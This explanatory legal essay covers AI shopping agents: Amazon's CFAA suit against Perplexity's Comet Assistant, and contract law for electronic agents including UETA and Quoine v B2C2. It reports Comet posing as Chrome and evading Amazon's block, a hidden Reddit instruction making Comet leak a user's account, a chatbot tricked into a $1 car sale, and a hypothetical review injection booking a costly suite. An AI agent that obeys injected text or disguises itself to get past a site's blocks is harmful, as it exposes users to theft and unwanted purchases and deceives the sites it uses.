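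Websites then relied more on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power had logged in to Facebook accounts with its users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that the users' consent was not enough to authorise the continued access. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw that person out despite the friend's permission.

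### Amazon's case against Comet

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in language-model agent, the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, and it does so in the user's logged-in account.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, gives Amazon's version of the dispute. In November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which made returns difficult, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Comet's agent was shopping in customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

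Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) interprets the ruling as extending the *Power Ventures* principle to AI agents, so that a site could refuse them even if its customers consented. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

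According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. On this view, Perplexity would be in much the same position as Power.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On 4 August 2026 the court rejected that view and vacated the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor describes the technical steps on which the decision depended. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next step, and the browser carries it out. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

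The judges then asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as its tool to access Amazon. They decided that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be responsible either, because the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that *Power Ventures* was different because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

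The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

Perplexity won with a more modest description of its product than it had given in public, and the court called the Assistant a tool. Perplexity had written in a blog post, quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, that software was becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent".

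The reasoning gives too much importance to the route a request takes. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping stops as soon as the connection to Perplexity ends, so the user cannot be acting alone. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* calls this dependence an accident of design, since Perplexity could supply a smaller model that runs on the user's computer, and Amazon would probably be no happier. But the post also warns that a company could send a user's browser commands that the user never requested. A request from the user's computer therefore doesn't prove that the user is in charge.

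An agent might have less legal protection if its browser runs in its maker's data centre rather than on the user's device, even if it does the same shopping on the same instructions. WSGR Data Advisor therefore recommends that agent makers avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

### What remains open

The decision concerns only the meaning of "access" in two laws, based on the evidence available before a trial. According to ZwillGen, the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a site. It also left open claims under other laws, including trespass. Amazon petitioned for reconsideration on 18 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10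 September, leaving the August ruling in place.

Users may face more risk than Perplexity does. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but the law professor Eric Goldman says in comments on the post that Amazon might now have claims against the users themselves. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon could presumably close the account of a customer who breaks them.

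Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the case, the brokers ran the software themselves with some continuing help from RMG. If so, Amazon might still win on another theory, even though its customers operate the Assistant.

### What each side has a right to want

Perplexity's best argument is the account holder's consent. The customer chose Comet, logged in and asked for the purchase, so the Assistant can see and buy only what she could herself. People already use screen readers and ad blockers on websites without asking permission. If a site could use its terms to dictate which software visitors use, it could forbid those too.

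Amazon's best argument is that it can't manage programs it can't recognise. If a faulty agent orders the wrong goods for thousands of customers, Amazon has to handle the returns and would want to know what caused them. Perplexity's use of Chrome's label is weak evidence of disguise on its own. Browser makers copy each other's labels because some sites treat unfamiliar browsers badly, and Chrome's own label includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari". But Perplexity kept the Chrome label after Amazon had explicitly asked it to identify the agent, so compatibility can't be the only reason for its choice.

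Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse to identify its agent, because Amazon had said it would use that information to restrict agents. BargainFinder behaved well, and three of its eight shops blocked it. As long as honest labelling gets agents blocked, their makers have an incentive to avoid labelling them honestly.

Security is a serious concern, though it doesn't clearly support a ban. The security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, showed that a hidden instruction on a Reddit page could make Comet hand over a user's Perplexity account and email. An attacker could also use an agent to buy things on Amazon or post fake reviews. But according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court found Amazon's evidence of such risks limited. Ordinary browsers also have dangerous bugs, and shops don't normally sue the browser makers over them. Some malicious text may be in product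 descriptions or photographs on Amazon's own pages, where Amazon is well placed to look for it.

Amazon also complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option. This is plausible, because agents in Microsoft's simulated market often accepted the first proposal they received. But missing these options would mostly hurt the customer, and the judges expected her to blame the Assistant she had chosen to use.

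SiliconANGLE (2025) considers the possible loss of advertising income central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Sellers pay to have their products appear high in Amazon's results, and an agent can ignore these placements. Amazon's own AI shopping assistant keeps customers on the site, where they still see the advertisements. A shop may reasonably want to protect this income, but doing so is different from protecting customers and often conflicts with their interests.

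In its letter, Amazon hardly mentions server load, which was central to eBay's case, and complains instead about the cost of tracing and blocking the agent. Comet visits the site when a user asks it to, which is close to what eBay wanted from Bidder's Edge in 1999.

### The disputes compared

| Agent | Source of its requests | Account used | Openly automated? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BargainFinder | Its maker's computers | None | Apparently yes | Three of eight shops blocked it |
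| Bidder's Edge | Its maker's computers, then other organisations' | None | Not once eBay blocked it | Injunction for eBay |
| Power Ventures | Its maker's computers | The user's | Not once Facebook blocked it | Facebook won |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's computer | The user's | No, it appeared as Chrome | Injunction for Amazon vacated |

Power and Perplexity both had the account holder's consent, and both evaded a block after the site told them to stop. They differed mainly in where their requests came from. A rule based on that difference is clear enough for agent makers to design around, but it is a poor test of whether an agent is safe, honest with the site or loyal to its user.

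### Agreements instead of lawsuits

Most shops in the 1990s never went to court. They could put a notice in robots.txt, block an unwelcome program or make a deal with its maker. eBay itself licensed a limited number of comparison sites. Price Watch, which Cybertalk recommended to people buying computer hardware, didn't need to read shops' pages because sellers entered their own prices and paid to be listed. This avoided putting load on shops' servers and misreading their pages, but the listings left out cheap shops that hadn't paid.

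Doorenbos and colleagues hoped that agents would eventually become so useful that customers would demand "agent-friendly interfaces" from shops. Some such interfaces now exist. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets participating shops send product data to an agent and accept its orders. Amazon offers a programming interface to partners who advertise its products, but the interface's terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping app.

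Agents also have better ways to identify themselves than a browser label, which any program can copy. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, an agent's maker adds a digital signature to each request. The site can then tell a real agent from an impostor, although it needs separate proof that the agent acts for a particular user.

Signatures would let Amazon apply different rules to different agents, such as allowing searches but requiring the customer to confirm a purchase. They would also make it easier for Amazon to shut out every agent except its own. Agent makers would have more reason to sign their requests if sites promised to admit agents that follow published rules. robots.txt never included such a promise, and Amazon has not offered Perplexity one.

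## Electronic agents in contract law: when the user is bound

Once a shop gives an agent access, the agent may buy something its user doesn't want. In the 1990s, when companies' computers were already ordering supplies from one another, lawyers took up the question of whether the user must pay. By 2000 the United States had laws that answered much of it.

### Contracts that nobody knows about

A contract normally needs two parties who agree on terms. Suppose a café owner has a program that orders coffee beans when her stock runs low, and a roaster has a program that accepts orders. At 3 a.m. her program orders 10 kilos at £15 a kilo and his accepts. Both people are asleep, so neither has agreed to this sale in any ordinary sense.

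Courts already had an approach to simpler machines. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning held that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by having it ready to take money, and a customer accepts by putting money in. This analysis works because the owner has fixed the price in advance. It fits less well when a program chooses the supplier, quantity and price itself.

### Tool, agent or legal person

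Legal scholars proposed several ways to fill the gap, and the proposals differ most when the program makes a mistake. Suppose the café's program orders 1,000 kilos instead of 10, so the bill is £15,000 instead of £150.

If the program is just a tool, like a fax machine, whatever it sends counts as the café owner's own message. She owes £15,000 unless she can rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually requires that the roaster knew of the error or had good reason to notice it. This gives her a strong incentive to test the program, but it attributes to her a choice she never made.

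Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, suggested in 1999 that courts could borrow the part of agency law that governs dealings between a principal and outsiders. Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed the idea in a 2011 book. Under agency law, a human buyer can bind the café owner only within the authority she gave him, or the authority her conduct led the roaster reasonably to believe he had. If she has never bought more than 20 kilos at a time, the roaster could hardly believe that someone had authority to buy 1,000 for her, and she would owe nothing. The roaster could normally then claim his loss from a human buyer, but if the buyer were a program, he would bear the loss himself because a program has no money. Another obstacle is that a legal agent must be a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law classed programs as instruments of the people who use them.

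Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, in their 1996 article "Can Computers Make Contracts?", considered whether a computer could be a legal person, as a company is. The program could then owe the £15,000. But unless someone gave it money or insurance, the roaster would be unable to collect the debt. The café owner could even use a program without either to escape her own debts.

For the coffee order, the tool and agency theories may well lead to the same result, since a roaster who ought to doubt the program's authority ought also to suspect a mistake. The theories differ more over who has the burden of proof. Under agency law, the roaster would generally have to show that the program appeared to have authority, whereas if the program is a tool, the café owner has to show that the roaster had reason to notice the error.

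### The rule that legislators chose

American legislators chose the tool theory. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999) for US states to adopt, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Despite the name, the official comments describe it as a tool with no will of its own.

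Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes the result to the person using it, and one of the official examples is a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. The café owner therefore has to pay for her 10 kilos. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted UETA.

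Section 10 protects people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's machine. If the café owner orders by hand on the roaster's website and types 1,000 instead of 10, she can undo the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the roaster promptly, follow his reasonable instructions for returning the beans, and not have used any. The roaster can't remove this right in his terms of sale, but she doesn't have it if his site shows her the order on a separate page and asks her to confirm it.

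The right covers only errors by individuals, so it doesn't help when her own program makes the mistake. It probably doesn't help either if she tells a language-model agent to buy 1,000 kilos when she means 10, because she made that error with her own agent, not with the roaster's.

One rule in Section 10 also covers machines. It applies when the two sides have agreed on a check for errors, such as repeating back any order over 50 kilos. If her program carried out the check but his didn't, and his would have caught the mistake by doing so, she can escape the order. Otherwise she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

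Congress passed a similar federal law, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN), in 2000. Under the text on Justia, a contract may not be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The clause gives no test for attribution, so difficult cases depend on other law.

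The same approach spread internationally. Under Article 12 of a United Nations (2005) convention, in force since 2013, a contract can't be challenged solely because no person reviewed what the machines did. The convention covers business between countries but not consumers' purchases. UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006), from the UN's commission on trade law, explicitly rejects the comparison with a human sales agent. An owner therefore can't limit her liability by arguing that her program misbehaved, though a principal sometimes can when an employee misbehaves.

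Both texts assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, but they anticipated programs that would learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws quoted Allen and Widdison on this point and left it to the courts to adapt.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied the general law of mistake to trades that only machines were involved in making. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed standing offers to buy and sell on it, making about 98% of such trades itself. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers.

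B2C2, another trader, used a program that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, the exchange had few orders left from which to set a sensible price, and its software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

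Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that Quoine had not drawn users' attention to the notice well enough to make it part of the contract.

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a basic term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known and acted unconscionably. In 2005 the same court had ruled that a web shop did not have to sell laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 each, because the buyers knew that the price was wrong. In Quoine's case, nobody knew about the trades until after they had happened.

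Four of the five judges decided for B2C2. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might come about.

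The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. The customers' orders were to buy at the best available price, and the software did so. The customers were wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the contract. The judges compared this to someone who accepts an offer because an outsider has lied to them. The contract stands if the person who made the offer knew nothing of the lie.

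### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought the majority's question was artificial. Boonen could not have foreseen these particular trades, so asking what he knew when he wrote the program ignored everything that made them absurd. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

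Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 had recognised the error at once and returning the bitcoin would apparently have harmed nobody. In his view, Quoine's carelessness did not change this, because a mouse chewing through the cable to its trading program could have had the same result. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produces.

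The majority replied that the parties had agreed to trade without a final check of the terms, and that a court should not add one afterwards. This is a serious point in a fast market. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance's solution would have been harder to apply if B2C2 had argued that undoing the trades would harm it or those buyers.

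On the facts as argued, though, the dissent is more convincing. The majority's test covers a programmer who sets out to exploit other people's mistakes, but not one who never considers why anybody would pay 250 times the market price.

It is also hard to apply to a language-model agent, which may respond differently to the same message and has no fallback price that somebody typed in. The people who trained the model know nothing about the trade, and the user may know only what she asked for. A Singapore law article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, discusses whose knowledge should count in such cases.

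A user who told her agent to look for pricing errors would presumably know enough to lose the bargain. But suppose she asked only for a cheap printer, and the model flagged the S$66 price as a typing error before buying. Agency law generally treats a human agent's knowledge as the principal's, so she would lose the printer if an employee had noticed the error and bought it. If the software is just a tool, there is no agent's knowledge to attribute to her, and she might be able to keep the printer.

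### A model law for unpredictable systems

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, covers systems that are not deterministic. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that earlier texts assumed each party had programmed its own system or had someone do so. The Model Law allows for users who rely on a system run by another company and have little control over it.

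Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This applies even if the result was unexpected. If it is unclear who the user is, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

Article 8 softens the result by preventing the other party from relying on an agent's action if its user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The café owner could use this against a roaster who insisted on delivering 1,000 kilos to a shop that normally takes 10. The article is optional because some who worked on the text thought existing law was enough and worried about interfering with it.

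Article 8 might have changed the outcome for Quoine's customers, who could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But it doesn't specify when the other party must have had the relevant knowledge, so a court might still have to choose between the day Boonen wrote the program and the morning after the trades. Article 8 is also subject to any agreement between the parties, and B2C2 could have pointed to the rule that completed orders were irreversible. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on how to establish what a party knew or intended when a machine acted for it, but left this to judges.

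### Exceeding instructions

Under UETA, two Claude agents can make a valid contract for a folding bike without anyone reviewing it. Anthropic therefore overstated the case when it wrote in its Project Deal report that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". In an ordinary market, the man whose agent bought him a second snowboard would probably have had to pay for it, since he had sent the agent to buy things and the seller had no reason to know what he already owned.

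Recent decisions on language models are consistent with this but don't settle every question about purchases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on Comet concerned access to Amazon's website, not who must pay if the Assistant buys the wrong thing.

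Suppose a woman gives her agent a limit of £120 for two concert tickets and it spends £400. If the seller didn't know about the limit, she probably has to pay whether the law treats the program as a tool or as an agent, because a private instruction doesn't usually affect an outsider. If the seller could see the limit in a signed purchase mandate, its claim would be weak, because the mandate would show that the agent had no authority to spend £400. The technical work on scope could therefore give users a legal protection that UETA doesn't spell out.

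Consumer law solves some of these problems more simply. In the EU and the UK, people can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, whether a person or a software agent made them. But this right doesn't cover concert tickets for a fixed date.

### Manipulation by the other side

Someone who tricks an agent into a deal can rarely enforce it. In December 2023 a man got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He obviously knew that the dealer did not intend this, so the ordinary law of mistake would defeat his claim. A shop that hides a line in its page telling agents to choose the £400 package would be in a similar position, although the buyer would first have to find the line.

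Milder influence is harder to judge. A shop might openly label one product "recommended for AI assistants", or get its offer to the agent first. Sellers may legally praise their goods generously to people, who know to be skeptical, but a model might give the label far too much weight. Neither UETA nor the Model Law sets a limit on such persuasion.

The user's position is worse when the manipulator is an outsider. Suppose an attacker posts a hotel review containing a prompt injection, and the user's agent reads it and books a £900 suite. The hotel did nothing wrong, so it could probably hold her to the booking on the Quoine majority's reasoning about an outsider's lie. UNCITRAL's guide counts third-party interference as a possible cause of an unexpected action, but Article 8 would help her only if the hotel knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect to book the suite.

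### The provider's liability

UETA's comments attribute a message to the person "operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were often the same person or company, but a language-model agent has a user who operates it and a provider who trained it. The Model Law attributes the purchase to the user and leaves any claim she may have against the provider to other law.

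That claim is uncertain because the provider's terms of service may limit what it owes her, and she may struggle to show that it was careless when even careful providers can't prevent every error. A California law in force since January 2026 stops the developers and users of an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the buyer still has to establish that the provider is liable. New EU rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not money spent on the wrong tickets.

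Few people would sue over the extra £280, so whether the woman gets it back will probably depend more on the refund policies of the shop, her card company and the provider than on any theory of what her agent is.
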